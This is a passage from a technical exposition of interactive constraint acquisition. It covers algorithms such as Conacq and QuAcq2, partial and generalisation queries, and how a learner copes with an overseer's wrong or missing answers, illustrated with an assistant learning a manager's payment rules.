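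Checking for convergence is much harder. They prove that it is coNP-complete, which means that a "no" always has short evidence, but no known method reaches the answer quickly in every large problem. The evidence is two surviving candidates and a case on which they disagree, so a "yes" requires ruling out every such disagreement.

The proof translates a well-known hard problem into a question about convergence. The problem is to decide whether the points of a graph can be coloured with three colours so that no two joined points match. For any graph, Bessiere and colleagues construct a bias and a list of answered cases. The strictest survivor rejects every colouring, while a looser survivor also accepts the valid ones, if there are any. The version space has therefore converged exactly when the graph has no valid colouring, so a fast test for convergence would also be a fast test for whether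 a valid colouring exists.

In practice, Conacq adds rules such as "x ≤ y and y ≤ z imply x ≤ z" to its record. For each constraint in the strictest remaining candidate, a logic solver then checks whether another remaining candidate does not require it. Finding every such rule would take too long, so Bessiere and colleagues generated only those with two premises in their experiments.

Finding a question that violates exactly a chosen number t of undecided constraints is NP-hard, so again no known method is fast on every problem. Such a question must satisfy all the other undecided constraints, so finding it means solving a constraint problem. The proof again uses graph colouring. Each point of the graph represents a payment, each colour represents one of three weeks, and each line represents an undecided ≠ constraint. A schedule that violates none of these constraints is a valid colouring.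 Bessiere and colleagues then add t constraints that every schedule violates, so a question with exactly t violations exists only if the graph has a valid colouring.

These results concern the worst case, and solvers often do far better. But the person answering the questions can still face long waits. *Efficient Multiple Constraint Acquisition* (Tsouros and Stergiou, 2021) reports that QuAcq, a later system that also has to construct its questions, can take more than 30 minutes to generate a single question when it has nearly finished learning Sudoku.

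The fourth result concerns the overseer's time, which a faster computer cannot reduce. Suppose there are n pairs of switches, each switch set to 0 or 1, and the rule specifies for each pair whether the two switches must match or differ. There are 2^n such rules, and any complete setting of the switches satisfies exactly one of them. If the overseer rejects a setting, that rules out only one candidate, so in the worst case the learner needs 2^n − 1 membership queries. Ten pairs may take 1,023 questions, the same number as the ten single switches in the earlier example.

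A single accepted setting would reveal this whole rule. Bessiere and colleagues want the result to hold even for a learner that starts with an accepted case, so they add a third value, 2, and let both kinds of rule allow a pair to be 2, 2. The setting with 2 everywhere is then acceptable under every candidate and reveals nothing. They claim in their proof that a refusal still removes at most one candidate, but this is false for settings that mix 2 with other values. If the learner sets one pair to 0, 0 and all the others to 2, the answer shows whether that pair has to match, so ten such questions identify the whole rule. Adding constraints to every candidate that require 2 to appear either everywhere or nowhere repairs the theorem. The overseer then refuses every mixed setting whatever the rest of her rule is, so those questions teach the learner nothing.

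### Showing only part of a case

The mixed settings worked because a pair set to 2, 2 was never in doubt, so the answer depended on only one pair. A partial query isolates one pair directly by showing the overseer only those two switches, leaving the rest blank, and asking whether anything is already wrong. Ten questions are then enough, instead of 1,023.

QuAcq, which Bessiere, Daoudi and colleagues, in *New Approaches to Constraint Acquisition*, describe, is built on this idea. Its main loop is short:

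1. Find a case that satisfies everything learned so far and violates at least one undecided constraint. If there is none, stop.
2. Show it to the overseer. If she accepts it, strike out every constraint it violates and return to step 1.
3. If she refuses it, use partial queries to find the variables in one violated constraint of the target.
4. Find the relation between those variables, add that constraint to the learned ones, and return to step 1.

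Conacq stores a refusal as an open condition, which it may resolve much later. QuAcq follows each refusal with further queries until it has found one constraint responsible, so it needs only two lists, one of learned constraints and one of undecided constraints. The learned list alone is the loosest set of constraints still consistent with the answers, and the two lists together are the strictest.

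### Tracing one refusal

Tsouros and Stergiou use an example with eight variables that can take the values 1 to 8. If the variables are payments and the values are weeks, the target constraints are that payments 1 and 2, payments 1 and 3, and payments 3 and 4 must not share a week. The bias, which is the set of candidate constraints, consists of one ≠ constraint for each of the 28 pairs. The learner first shows the schedule 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, and the manager refuses it. Only payments 1, 2 and 3 share a week in this schedule, so at least one of the three pairs among them must be forbidden.

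QuAcq looks for the pair by repeatedly cutting the schedule in half. It shows only payments 1 to 4, and she refuses. It shows payments 1 and 2, and she refuses again. It then shows payment 1 alone and payment 2 alone, and she accepts both, so the violated constraint must involve the two together. Three of these four partial queries were unnecessary. The first refusal was certain because all the suspects were among the first four payments, and she was bound to accept each single payment because no constraint in the bias involves only one.

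*Learning Constraints through Partial Queries* (Bessiere, Carbonnel and colleagues, 2023) presents QuAcq2, the later version, which compares the lists of suspects before it asks. It skips those three questions, shows only payments 1 and 2, and learns x1 ≠ x2 from the refusal.

The search is more useful when there are many suspects. Suppose QuAcq2 has also learned x1 ≠ x3 and now shows the schedule 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2. This satisfies both learned constraints and puts 21 undecided pairs in the same week. She refuses it, and the search goes as follows:

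| Payments shown | Answer | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | unacceptable | a forbidden pair is among these four |
| 1, 2, 3 | acceptable | payments 2 and 3 may share a week; payment 4 is in the forbidden pair |
| 1, 2, 4 | acceptable | payments 2 and 4 may share a week; payment 3 is in the forbidden pair |

Adding payment 4 to an acceptable fragment made it unacceptable, so payment 4 must be part of the forbidden pair. The same reasoning applies to payment 3. Three partial queries have identified the forbidden pair among 21 candidates, and the two acceptances have also permanently ruled out two other pairs.

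In this example, ≠ is the only possible relation, so no further questions are needed. If the bias also contained ≤ and ≥, there would be three possible reasons why the manager refused to have payments 3 and 4 in the same week: they must be in different weeks, payment 3 must go first, or payment 4 must go first. The learner shows payment 3 in week 1 and payment 4 in week 2. If the manager accepts, payment 4 does not have to go first. The learner then swaps the weeks. If she accepts again, the weeks only have to differ. If she refuses the swap, payment 3 has to go first, and QuAcq2 records both ≤ and ≠ for the pair. The original QuAcq could learn only one constraint from its language for each set of variables, so it could learn this rule only if the language already included "strictly before".

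A refusal at this stage may be due to a constraint other than the one being tested. Bessiere and colleagues give an example with five variables in which x2 + x3 must not equal x4, and x2 must be less than x3. The learner has found that x2, x3 and x4 are together in some violated constraint, and tests the relation by showing the values 3, 2, 1. The overseer refuses because 3 is not less than 2, even though the sum constraint is satisfied. To avoid attributing the refusal to the wrong constraint, QuAcq2 searches after every such refusal for a violated constraint on fewer variables. Here it learns x2 < x3 first, then returns to the sum.

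The dialogue is shorter when the overseer can say more than "no". If the manager points to the two payments that clash, the learner doesn't have to search for the variables. If she also names the constraint, as Freuder and Wallace's matchmaker customer did, the learner doesn't have to search for the relation either.

A refused case may also violate several target constraints at once. The first schedule put payments 1, 2 and 3 together and so violated both x1 ≠ x2 and x1 ≠ x3. QuAcq finds one of them and then constructs a new case. MultiAcq finds every target constraint that the refused case violates, but the number of questions it needs per constraint grows in proportion to the number of variables. Tsouros and Stergiou's MQuAcq also finds all the violated constraints but uses QuAcq's halving search, so the number of questions per constraint grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables.

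### How many questions partial queries need

For a constraint on s variables in a case with n variables, the search needs at most about 2s log2 n partial queries. Finding a pair among eight payments takes at most 12, and finding a pair among a thousand takes at most about 40. The bound grows with the logarithm of n because the search repeatedly halves the set of variables. It reaches each variable in the constraint after at most log2 n splits and makes at most one extra call for each of these splits.

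Bessiere and colleagues prove that QuAcq2 needs on the order of m log n + b questions to learn the whole network, where m is the number of constraints in the target, n is the number of variables, and b is the number of constraints in the bias. The first term covers the questions used to find the target's constraints, and the second covers those used to rule out the other constraints in the bias. The bound is polynomial because a bias of relations between pairs grows only with the square of the number of variables. It assumes that each constraint involves a small, fixed number of variables and that the set of relations doesn't grow with the problem.

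The second term can be larger than the first. With 20 payments and three relations for every pair, b is 570, even if the manager has only one rule. An accepted case may eliminate many constraints, so the actual number can be much lower, but the bound doesn't guarantee this.

Any method of asking about fragments will sometimes need many questions. Suppose each of 20 payments can go out in any of three weeks, and her rules may forbid a payment from the first ten to share a week with a payment from the last ten. There are 100 such pairs, and any subset of them may be forbidden, which gives 2 to the power of 100 possible sets of rules. Each answer is only a yes or a no, so some of these sets take at least 100 questions to learn. Bessiere and colleagues use this argument to show that when the language contains ≠ or "strictly before" and the variables can take three or more values, the number of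 questions must grow with the square of the number of variables. QuAcq2 exceeds this by at most a logarithmic factor. If the only relation is equality, the rules divide the variables into groups that must have the same value. QuAcq2 then needs at most about n log n questions for n variables, and no learner can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

Even with partial queries, QuAcq's solver has to find a case that satisfies the rules learned so far and violates at least one undecided rule. This is hardest near the end, when few such cases remain. If the learner gives up then, its rules fit all the answers, but other rules might too. *Efficient Multiple Constraint Acquisition* and *Guided Bottom-Up Interactive Constraint Acquisition* (2023) both call this *premature convergence*. QuAcq2 can reduce the solving time by leaving some variables blank in its main questions too, which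 makes each one easier to construct.

### Judging fragments

Partial queries require the overseer to judge an incomplete case, and her answer has to match the algorithm's definition exactly. "Acceptable" means that the fragment breaks no rule by itself, whether or not she could complete it.

Suppose payments 1, 2 and 3 must all go out in different weeks, and payment 3 can only go out in week 1 or 2. The learner shows payment 1 in week 1 and payment 2 in week 2, with the rest blank. The correct answer is "acceptable", because these two payments break no rule. But a manager who plans ahead will notice that payment 3 no longer has a week to go in, and she may well reject the example. The learner would then look for a rule against this arrangement of payments 1 and 2, and there is none. Bessiere and colleagues define the correct answer this way because deciding whether a partial schedule can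 be completed is an NP-complete problem, which nobody should have to solve to answer a question. But people who make schedules are used to planning ahead, so the instructions would have to tell the manager to judge only the payments shown.

She could also misread a blank and refuse a schedule that leaves out the rent because the rent is missing. This is less likely if the assistant asks about two payments ("may these go out in the same week?") than if it shows her a monthly plan with gaps.

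Bessiere and colleagues expect most partial queries to be easier than complete ones, since many are parts of a case the overseer has already seen and others contain only a few variables. This seems right for clashes between two payments, where the partial query shows the clash with everything else removed. It is less convincing for judgements that depend on context. A sentence that seems rude on its own may be fine in the letter it came from, in which case the learner can infer little about the letter from the overseer's verdict on the sentence.

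The learner never needs to see a complete acceptable case. This helps when nobody has solved the problem before, and it works even when the overseer's rules contradict each other. Bessiere and colleagues give an example in which the target constraints are x1 = x2, x2 = x3 and x1 ≠ x3, so no complete case is acceptable. QuAcq2 learns all three constraints with five questions. It shows the overseer 1, 1, 1, then two fragments of it, then 1, 1, 2 and 1, 2, 2. She accepts only the fragment with x1 and x2 both equal to 1. No case satisfies all the learned constraints, but they show her exactly which of her requirements conflict.

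### Asking whether a rule applies more widely

In real problems, the same rule often applies to many pairs of items. A firm that doesn't want payroll and rent in the same week may not want any two large payments in the same week, yet QuAcq has to learn the constraint on each pair separately. It needs more than 8,000 answers to learn the rules of Sudoku, which are mostly the same ≠ constraint on different pairs of cells.

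*Boosting Constraint Acquisition via Generalization Queries* (Bessiere, Coletta and colleagues, 2014) therefore lets the learner ask about whole groups of variables. The user first sorts the variables into types, such as teachers, rooms and time slots. When the learner has found a constraint on particular variables, it asks whether the same relation holds for all variables of those types. This is called a *generalisation query*. In the payments example, the learner would ask whether every pair of large payments must go out in different weeks. If the user says yes, it adds the constraint for all such pairs at once.

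Their example is the Zebra puzzle, in which the solver must work out who lives in which of five houses. The puzzle has 25 variables, one for each colour, nationality, drink, brand of cigarette and pet, and each variable's value is the number of a house. Suppose the learner has found that two particular colours must belong to different houses. It could generalise this constraint in eight ways, such as extending it to all pairs of colours, to one of the two colours paired with every other variable, or to all pairs of variables in the puzzle.

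The order of the questions matters because one answer can settle several questions. A "no" to a generalisation also rules out every broader one, and a "yes" also confirms every narrower one. The learner could first ask whether the second of the two colours must be in a different house from every other variable in the puzzle. The answer is no, which also rules out the two broader generalisations that include this one. The learner could then ask whether all pairs of colours must be in different houses. The answer is yes, which also confirms two narrower generalisations. Finally, it could ask whether the first colour must be in a different house from every other variable, and the answer, no, rules out what is left. A learner that starts with the broadest generalisation and leaves "all pairs of colours" until last needs eight questions instead of three to reach the same result.

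Bessiere and colleagues suggest ordering the questions by rules of thumb, such as starting with the generalisation that covers the fewest variables, because it has the best chance of a "yes". They also suggest stopping after a set number of "no" answers in a row. This saves questions, but the learner may miss the broadest generalisation that holds.

Answering these queries takes more than recognition. To correctly answer yes about ten large payments, the manager has to be sure that none of the 45 pairs is an exception. She is judging a rule stated by the learner, as she would in an equivalence query, though the rule is much smaller. A "no" is easier, since one harmless pair is enough to justify it. Tsouros and Stergiou note that generalisation queries require more expertise from the user. Someone also has to supply the types. In later work, Daoudi and colleagues had the learner infer the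 types from the structure of the constraints it had already found, but the user still has to answer the general question.

If she cannot answer it, the learner can go back to showing her cases. It has already found one forbidden pair among the ten large payments, so it can ask about the other 44 pairs one at a time. Each question is then about two particular payments in the same week, the kind of case she could judge from the start.

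## What theory says about wrong and missing answers

So far the manager has judged every case correctly, but real overseers make mistakes. They may call an unacceptable case acceptable (a *false permission*) or an acceptable case unacceptable (a *false prohibition*). They may also decline to answer (an *omission*). Bessiere and colleagues designed Conacq's questions assuming that none of this happens, and left errors and omissions to future research. Most of the theory comes from elsewhere, chiefly coding theory and work on learning with unreliable teachers.

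### Why the learner doesn't notice a wrong answer

As explained earlier, a learner that asks only informative queries can never reach collapse, whatever answers it gets. A dialogue with wrong answers therefore converges as smoothly as one without them.

In the example with sixteen payment limits, halving gives no sign that an answer is wrong. It takes four questions, and each of the 16 possible sequences of answers is what a manager with one of the limits would give if she made no mistakes. Suppose a manager accepts levels 9 and 13, then refuses levels 15 and 14. Her limit could be 13, or it could be 12 and she accepted level 13 by mistake.

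To detect a mistake, the learner has to ask about cases whose answers are already implied. After settling on 13 as the limit, it could ask about levels 13 and 14 again. If one of the overseer's first four answers was wrong and she answers correctly this time, she will contradict an earlier answer by refusing level 13 if her limit is lower or accepting level 14 if it is higher. The check raises the number of questions from four to six and shows only that there was a mistake somewhere.

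Constraint acquisition has moved away from such checks. Bessiere and colleagues count it as an improvement that QuAcq2 "never asks redundant queries and never collapses". When the target lies outside the bias, the original QuAcq either converges on a wrong network or reports a collapse, whereas QuAcq2 stops when one network remains and returns it. The change saves the overseer some useless questions when the answers are correct and the bias is adequate. Otherwise, it removes a warning that QuAcq sometimes gave.

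### One wrong answer among several constraints

In the scheduling example, the manager's only rule was that payroll (payment 1) and rent (payment 4) must not go out in the same week. After the first three schedules, six ≠ constraints remained, and her refusal of 1, 1, 1, 1 meant at least one was in the target.

Suppose the learner next shows her 1, 2, 3, 1, where only payroll and rent share a week, and she overlooks the clash and accepts. Conacq strikes out x1 ≠ x4, the only true constraint. It then shows 1, 1, 2, 3; 2, 1, 1, 3; 2, 3, 1, 1; and 1, 3, 1, 2. She correctly accepts all four, and each acceptance strikes out another constraint. Only x2 ≠ x4 is left to explain her refusal of 1, 1, 1, 1, so the learner returns it as her rule. This took five questions, the same number as the dialogue without errors. Of the 256 possible schedules, the learned rule allows 48 that she would refuse and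 forbids 48 that she would accept.

The manager never said anything about payments 2 and 4. Her one wrong answer made the learner discard the true constraint, x1 ≠ x4, and her four correct answers led the learner to attribute the refusal to whichever constraint it had not yet tested. If she had also had a second rule, such as x2 ≠ x3, that rule would have explained the refusal, and the learner would have lost x1 ≠ x4 without inventing a replacement.

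Now suppose she answers correctly about everything except 1, 1, 2, 3, which she wrongly refuses. Conacq adds x1 ≠ x2 to the target. That constraint also explains the refusal of 1, 1, 1, 1, so the learner can no longer find x1 ≠ x4 by elimination and has to test it directly. After six questions it has learned both x1 ≠ x2 and x1 ≠ x4. The assistant will follow her real rule but will also avoid 48 of the 192 schedules she would accept.

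To check for constraints that shouldn't be there, the learner needs only one schedule for each constraint it has learned. A lost constraint could be any of those it has struck out, which are usually far more numerous, but one schedule can test several of them. In the example of the manager with two rules, a false permission left the learner with only x2 ≠ x3. The schedules 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1, 2, 1, 1 satisfy that constraint and between them violate the other five ≠ constraints. The manager would accept both if the learner were right, but she refuses them because each puts payroll and rent together.

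A contradiction doesn't identify the wrong answer. In the dialogue that ended with x2 ≠ x4, the learner could check the result by showing her 2, 1, 3, 1, which she would accept. Her answers would then imply that any two payments may share a week but all four may not. Any one of seven answers could be the mistake, including the refusal of 1, 1, 1, 1, in which case she has no rule. Conacq can only report that the version space has collapsed.

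### Errors on the payment chain

The two strategies for finding a payment limit differ in how sensitive they are to wrong answers. Suppose the manager's limit is 12 and each answer independently has a 10% chance of being wrong. If every answer is correct, halving requires asking about levels 9, 13, 11 and 12, while climbing requires asking about every level from 2 to 13.

| Strategy | Questions if no answer is wrong | Right limit | Too permissive | Too strict |
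|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 4 | 66% | 9% | 25% |
| Climbing | 12 | 28% | 3% | 69% |
| Halving, majority of three answers | 12 | 89% | 3% | 8% |
| Climbing, majority of three answers | 36 | 71% | 2% | 27% |

Halving finds the limit if all four answers are correct, which has a probability of 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Climbing needs twelve correct answers in a row. Her first wrong refusal ends the dialogue, so climbing has a 47% chance of settling on level 6 or lower, which is at most half her real limit. Climbing rarely ends up too permissive, because it reaches level 13 only after she has correctly accepted eleven payments, whereas halving can reach it after one. Climbing is still the better choice if a limit that is too permissive does more than about seven times as much harm as one that is too strict.

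These figures depend on where the limit is. With a limit of 3, climbing needs only three correct answers and is right 73% of the time, more often than halving.

### Asking again

When errors are independent, even between repeats of the same question, the learner can ask each question several times and take the majority answer, as Sakakibara proposed in 1991. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the majority of three is wrong 2.8% of the time, so halving is right with probability 0.972⁴, or 89%. This takes twelve questions, or about 8.7 on average if the learner stops repeating a question once two answers agree.

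The learner could run the whole halving dialogue three times and keep the middle of the three limits, rather than take a majority on each question. That also takes twelve questions, but it finds the right limit only 82% of the time, because a single wrong answer makes that run's limit wrong.

Longer dialogues require more repetition of each question. Finding one limit among a million possibilities takes twenty questions that each halve what remains, and the majority answer to every question must be right. With three answers per question, the learner succeeds only 57% of the time. Seven answers per question raise this to 95%, but require 140 answers in total.

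### Weighing candidates instead of deleting them

Much of that repetition is wasted, since the learner checks every answer equally thoroughly even when later answers would have exposed a mistake. A more economical learner keeps every candidate and changes its weight, which is its probability given the answers so far:

1. Ask about the level that splits the total weight most evenly.
2. Multiply the weight of each limit that agrees with the answer by 0.9, and the weight of each limit that disagrees by 0.1.
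3. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Stop if one limit has enough weight, and otherwise return to step 1.

If the manager's limit is 12 and she wrongly accepts level 13 the first time she sees it, the dialogue begins like this:

| Level shown | Answer | Weight of limit 12 | Heaviest limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | acceptable | 11% | 9 to 16, 11% each |
| 13 | acceptable (wrong) | 2% | 13 to 16, 22% each |
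| 15 | unacceptable | 4% | 13 and 14, 36% each |
| 14 | unacceptable | 7% | 13, 60% |
| 13 | unacceptable | 17% | 9 to 13, 17% each |

Candidate elimination would have discarded limit 12 after the second answer and converged on 13 after the fourth. Here, level 13 splits the weight most evenly after the fourth answer, so the learner asks about it again, and the overseer's correct answer cancels the effect of her earlier mistake. If she then answers correctly about levels 11, 12 and 13, limit 12 has 79% of the weight after eight questions.

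The learner can also use the weights to decide when to stop. If it waits until one limit has 95% of the weight, it will be right in at least 95% of dialogues, provided all limits were equally likely at the start and it knows the true error rate. If it assumes an error rate of 1% when the true rate is 10%, it will stop too early and be wrong more often than it expects.

This problem is known as *noisy binary search*. Marat Burnashev and Kamil Zigangirov analysed a method for it in 1974 and showed that the number of questions stays proportional to log N, as it is without errors. Nowak gave a noise-tolerant version of greedy splitting with the same property, under conditions on the candidates like those described earlier. In 2007, Richard Karp and Robert Kleinberg studied the case where the error rate is unknown. They assumed only that the chance of acceptance falls as the level rises, and their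 method looks for the level where that chance crosses a chosen value, such as one half.

There is a limit to how far any method can reduce the cost of errors. When each answer is wrong with probability p, the learner needs about

log2 N / (1 − H(p)) questions, where H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p).

H(p), the *binary entropy*, measures how much uncertainty the errors add to each answer. It is 0 if answers are never wrong and 1 if they are no better than coin tosses. The formula comes from the same kind of counting as the log2 N bound. In a long dialogue of q questions, about a fraction p of the answers will be wrong, and those errors can be placed in roughly 2 to the power of qH(p) ways. The answers must determine both the candidate and which answers are wrong, so 2 to the power of q must be at least N times that number. Solving for q gives the formula.

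For p = 0.1, H(p) is about 0.47, so errors nearly double the number of questions. With a million limits, the learner needs about 38 questions instead of 20, while repetition took 140. At p = 0.25 the number is more than five times as large as without errors, and it grows without bound as p approaches one half. For chains of limits, weighing methods come close to this rate when N is large. With sixteen limits the formula gives 7.5, which is too low in practice because it leaves out the last few questions that confirm the answer. The number of these questions depends on the confidence required and hardly at all on N.

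### A fixed number of lies

We can assume that the overseer gives at most a fixed number of wrong answers, instead of having a chance of error on every answer. This is the assumption behind the *Rényi–Ulam game*, named after the mathematicians Alfréd Rényi and Stanisław Ulam. One player thinks of a number, and the other tries to find it by asking yes-or-no questions, but up to a fixed number of the answers may be lies.

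With sixteen candidates and at most one lie, seven questions are enough if the learner may ask any yes-or-no question. Each candidate can produce eight different sequences of seven answers, one with no lie and seven with a single lie. Sixteen candidates therefore produce 16 × 8 = 128 sequences, which is exactly the number of possible sequences of seven yes-or-no answers (2 to the power of 7). Six questions are too few because they allow only 64 sequences, and the sixteen candidates would need 16 × 7 = 112. Allowing for a single lie raises the number of questions needed from four to seven.

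The manager cannot play this game as it stands, because it includes questions such as "is your limit 3, 5, 6 or 12?", and she doesn't know her limit. If the learner may ask only whether a particular level is acceptable, it needs eight questions. Seven are too few because the first question, about level 9, leaves 64 combinations of a limit and a place for the lie. The best second question splits these into 33 and 31, and the five remaining questions can distinguish only 32 combinations.

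Some constraint learners that work from past examples also tolerate a few errors, by counting the evidence for each constraint. Bessiere and colleagues describe SeqAcq, which keeps a constraint if it rejects at least A refused examples and fewer than R accepted ones, with standard settings of A = 50 and R = 1. In BayesAcq, which they also describe, a single accepted example can be treated as a mistake if a constraint that rejects it also rejects more than 100 refused examples. Tolerating errors this way takes more examples than a person answering questions one at a time can give, though old records can supply enough.

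### When the same question gets the same wrong answer

Repetition and weighing both rely on asking again to produce new evidence. A *persistent error* is a wrong answer that the overseer repeats whenever she sees the same question. If the manager accepts level 13 because she has misremembered the firm's credit limit, she will accept it three times out of three. Repetition then confirms the mistake, and weighing makes things worse because it counts each repeated answer as independent support. In the table above, a second acceptance of level 13 would have raised the weight of limit 13 from 60% to 84%, although the learner would have learned nothing new.

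Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, point out that a method designed for persistent errors also works when errors vary, since the learner can store the first answer to each question and reuse it. The reverse isn't true, because repeating a question gets the same wrong answer when errors are persistent, so the learner has to ask about different cases that bear on the same point.

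How well this works on the payment chain depends on which level she misjudges. If she persistently refuses level 9, her acceptance of levels 10, 11 and 12 outweighs the mistake. If she persistently accepts level 13, no other question helps, because only level 13 distinguishes a limit of 12 from a limit of 13. With persistent errors on 10% of levels, a learner that asks about all fifteen undecided levels once and chooses the limit that contradicts the fewest answers, breaking ties at random, finds a limit of 12 about 71% of the time. Halving finds it 66% of the time with four questions, so the eleven extra questions add very little, though they make large mistakes less likely. When errors vary instead of persisting, twelve questions are enough to find it 89% of the time.

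In the scheduling problem, the learner has more ways to work around a persistent error. If the manager overlooked the clash in 1, 2, 3, 1, the learner can test the same constraint with 2, 1, 3, 2 or 4, 2, 1, 4. This helps if she misjudged only that schedule, but not if she has forgotten that payroll and rent come out of the same account, because she will then misjudge every schedule that puts them together.

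Another overseer may not share the misunderstanding. Bessiere and colleagues show that Conacq can easily combine several users' answers by keeping only the candidates that agree with all of them. If two managers' answers lead to different rules, no candidate is left. The learner can then detect the disagreement, but not whether one manager made a mistake or the two have different rules.

A learner that needs a rule to be right about most cases, but not necessarily all, can average over many different questions so that individual mistakes largely cancel out. *Learning with queries corrupted by classification noise*, by Jackson, Shamir and Shwartzman, uses this approach against persistent errors to learn rules made of several alternative conditions. The method works if mistakes are independent from case to case and all cases are equally likely. It would miss a rare payment that the overseer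 would always refuse.

### Missing answers

An omission is less harmful than an error because the learner knows which answer it lacks. If the manager's limit is 12 and she says "I don't know" about level 12, the learner can still establish that level 11 is acceptable and level 13 is not. Limits 11 and 12 both remain possible, but they differ only on level 12. Angluin and colleagues count this as success because, in their view, it doesn't matter how the learned rule classifies a borderline case that a person cannot classify. It may well matter for an assistant that makes payments, so the assistant should treat level 12 as undecided and ask her when such a payment comes up.

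Omissions can cost more when the rule has several parts. Suppose a payment may have an invoice, an approved supplier and a time within office hours, and the manager requires the first two. She has accepted a payment with all three. The method that Angluin and colleagues describe would go roughly as follows:

1. The learner shows a payment outside office hours that has both an invoice and an approved supplier. She accepts, so office hours are not required.
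2. It shows one that has only an invoice. She refuses, so she requires an approved supplier.
3. It shows one that has only an approved supplier. She doesn't know. She may require an invoice or she may not.
4. It shows one with an approved supplier and within office hours, but still without an invoice. She refuses. A rule that required only an approved supplier would have allowed this payment, so she requires an invoice as well.

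The omission added one question. If she had declined the fourth payment too, the two remaining rules would have differed only on payments she could not judge. Angluin and colleagues prove that the method needs at most nℓ + n + 1 questions for n properties and ℓ omissions. With twenty properties, the limit is 21 questions plus 20 for each omission.

They also show that many omissions can force a long dialogue. Suppose there are twenty properties and the manager requires eighteen of them. She declines to judge the payment that has all twenty and every payment that lacks just one. The learner then has to ask about the 190 payments that lack two properties. The manager accepts only one of these, so 21 omissions can force at least 189 further questions.

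Omissions are worst when they leave the learner not knowing where to look. Suppose the manager will approve exactly one of 64 invoices, filed in eight folders of eight. The learner can find it with at most ten yes-or-no questions, three to identify the folder and up to seven to identify the invoice. If she cannot answer the three questions about the folder, the learner may have to search every folder and need 63 questions. Angluin and colleagues prove that omissions never increase the number of questions much more than this. At each omission, their general method runs two copies of the learner, one for each possible answer, so each omission at most roughly doubles the number of questions.

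This assumes that an adversary chooses which answers are missing. Random omissions do much less damage. In *Randomly Fallible Teachers* (1994), Angluin and Slonim studied rules that list several sets of properties and accept any payment that has every property in at least one set, such as "an invoice and an approved supplier, or a small amount and a regular payee". Their method, which uses both membership and equivalence queries, finds such a rule exactly even when half of the membership queries go unanswered. The expected number of queries grows only with mn² for m sets and n properties. A variant tolerates answers that wrongly prohibit a payment, but not answers that wrongly permit one.

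A person is more likely to be unsure about a whole range, such as levels 10 to 13, than to omit answers adversarially or at random. Angluin and colleagues mention another model, by Frazier and others, in which the teacher is not allowed to answer "I don't know" if her other answers already imply the verdict. The learner then has to find out where she is sure. On the payment chain, this means finding the highest level she clearly accepts and the lowest she clearly refuses, which takes at most eight questions if the learner searches for one and then the other.

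### Wrong answers chosen by an adversary

Angluin and colleagues again assume the worst case for errors. An adversary picks up to ℓ cases that the overseer gets wrong, and the overseer gives the same wrong answer each time she is asked about one of them. Their learner can still find the rule exactly, but only because it can also ask equivalence queries, which the overseer always answers correctly.

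Their method for rules made of alternative sets of properties gives counterexamples priority over ordinary answers. The learner proposes a rule and receives a case that the rule misclassifies. If the case is acceptable, the learner removes its properties one at a time, asking a membership query each time, until it has a smaller set to add to the rule. If the case is unacceptable, the learner deletes every set that allows it, since only a wrong answer could have led the learner to add such a set. The learner stores all the counterexamples and checks them before asking the overseer anything, so she cannot repeat a mistake that a counterexample has already corrected.

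With three sets, twenty properties and five wrong answers, the method that Angluin and colleagues analyze needs up to 108 counterexamples and about 21,600 membership queries. If the same five answers were missing instead of wrong, 160 membership queries and a handful of proposed rules would be enough. Both results are upper limits, and they say that a better method for wrong answers may exist. But they prove that, for some rules, wrong answers force the learner to ask many more questions than missing answers do. In one construction, the rule accepts four out of twenty cases, plus one further case that encodes which four they are. With four missing answers, the learner needs at most 36 questions. If the overseer instead rejects every case, including the five that the rule accepts, her answers contain no information, and the learner needs at least 4,844 questions to go through the possible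 combinations.

They also give a method for making an ordinary learner tolerate errors. It runs the learner until a counterexample contradicts one of the overseer's earlier answers, then discards everything except the counterexamples and starts again. Each restart permanently corrects at least one wrong answer, so the number of runs is at most one more than the number of wrong answers. The method works for any class of rules where adding a list of individual exceptions doesn't make a rule much longer, such as decision trees. *Learning with Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Bisht, Bshouty and Khoury, 2004) extends the result to every efficiently learnable class that is closed under projection, meaning that fixing some features of a case always leaves a rule of the same kind. Its method can also handle errors in the equivalence queries.

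All of this relies on mostly reliable counterexamples, which the manager cannot provide by inspecting a proposed rule. They might come from practice, for example when an auditor reverses a payment or a supplier complains that one is missing. The learner could then recover from the manager's mistakes much as the theory describes, but only after the assistant had acted on the wrong rule.

### Errors near the boundary

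People probably make most of their mistakes on borderline cases, and these are easier to deal with than arbitrary mistakes. Suppose the manager's answers about levels 12 and 13 are unpredictable but she is right about every other level. Halving and climbing then always end with a limit of 11, 12 or 13, and neither needs extra questions. The learned rule can be wrong only about payments that she has trouble judging herself.

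In *Learning with Unreliable Boundary Queries*, Blum, Chalasani and colleagues (1997) allow wrong answers to membership queries near the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable cases, and assume that the cases that normally arise fall outside that region. Under these conditions, they show how to learn a rule that combines two limits, each on a weighted sum of a case's features. They also give methods for learning several restricted kinds of rule made of alternative sets of properties.

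The assumption about which cases normally arise matters because a learner that searches efficiently asks mostly about the boundary. *Learning Using Local Membership Queries* therefore limits the learner to questions about cases that differ from a real example in only a few features, on the grounds that people make more mistakes about unnatural cases. The learner can still learn some useful classes of rules efficiently under this restriction.

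But the assumption fails if the rent is a level 13 payment. The assistant then has to decide about a borderline payment every month, and the manager's unreliable answer about level 13 determines what it does.

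## Experiments with simulated overseers who answer correctly

The bounds above mostly concern the worst case. To find out how long a dialogue gets on a particular problem, researchers have a program play the overseer. The usual experiment goes like this:

1. The researchers choose a problem whose rules they know, such as Sudoku, and write the rules down as the target network.
2. They build a bias that contains those rules and many others.
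3. The learner asks its questions, and a program answers each one by checking the case against the target network.
4. The researchers count the questions and time how long the learner takes to prepare them, since a person would have to wait that long. Some also record how many variables each question shows.

This is a fair way to compare algorithms, because they all face the same target and get correct answers. But it tells us little about how people would do as overseers. A person could not check an 81-cell grid instantly, as the program does, and might tire or misread a blank. *Learning Size Independent Constraint Models from Input Data and Positive and Negative* (2026) describes this line of research as putting queries to a "hypothetical user", and the experiments don't test whether a real user could answer them. They also don't measure how often a designer's bias would miss a real overseer's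 rule, since the second step puts the target in the bias.

### One undecided constraint or several

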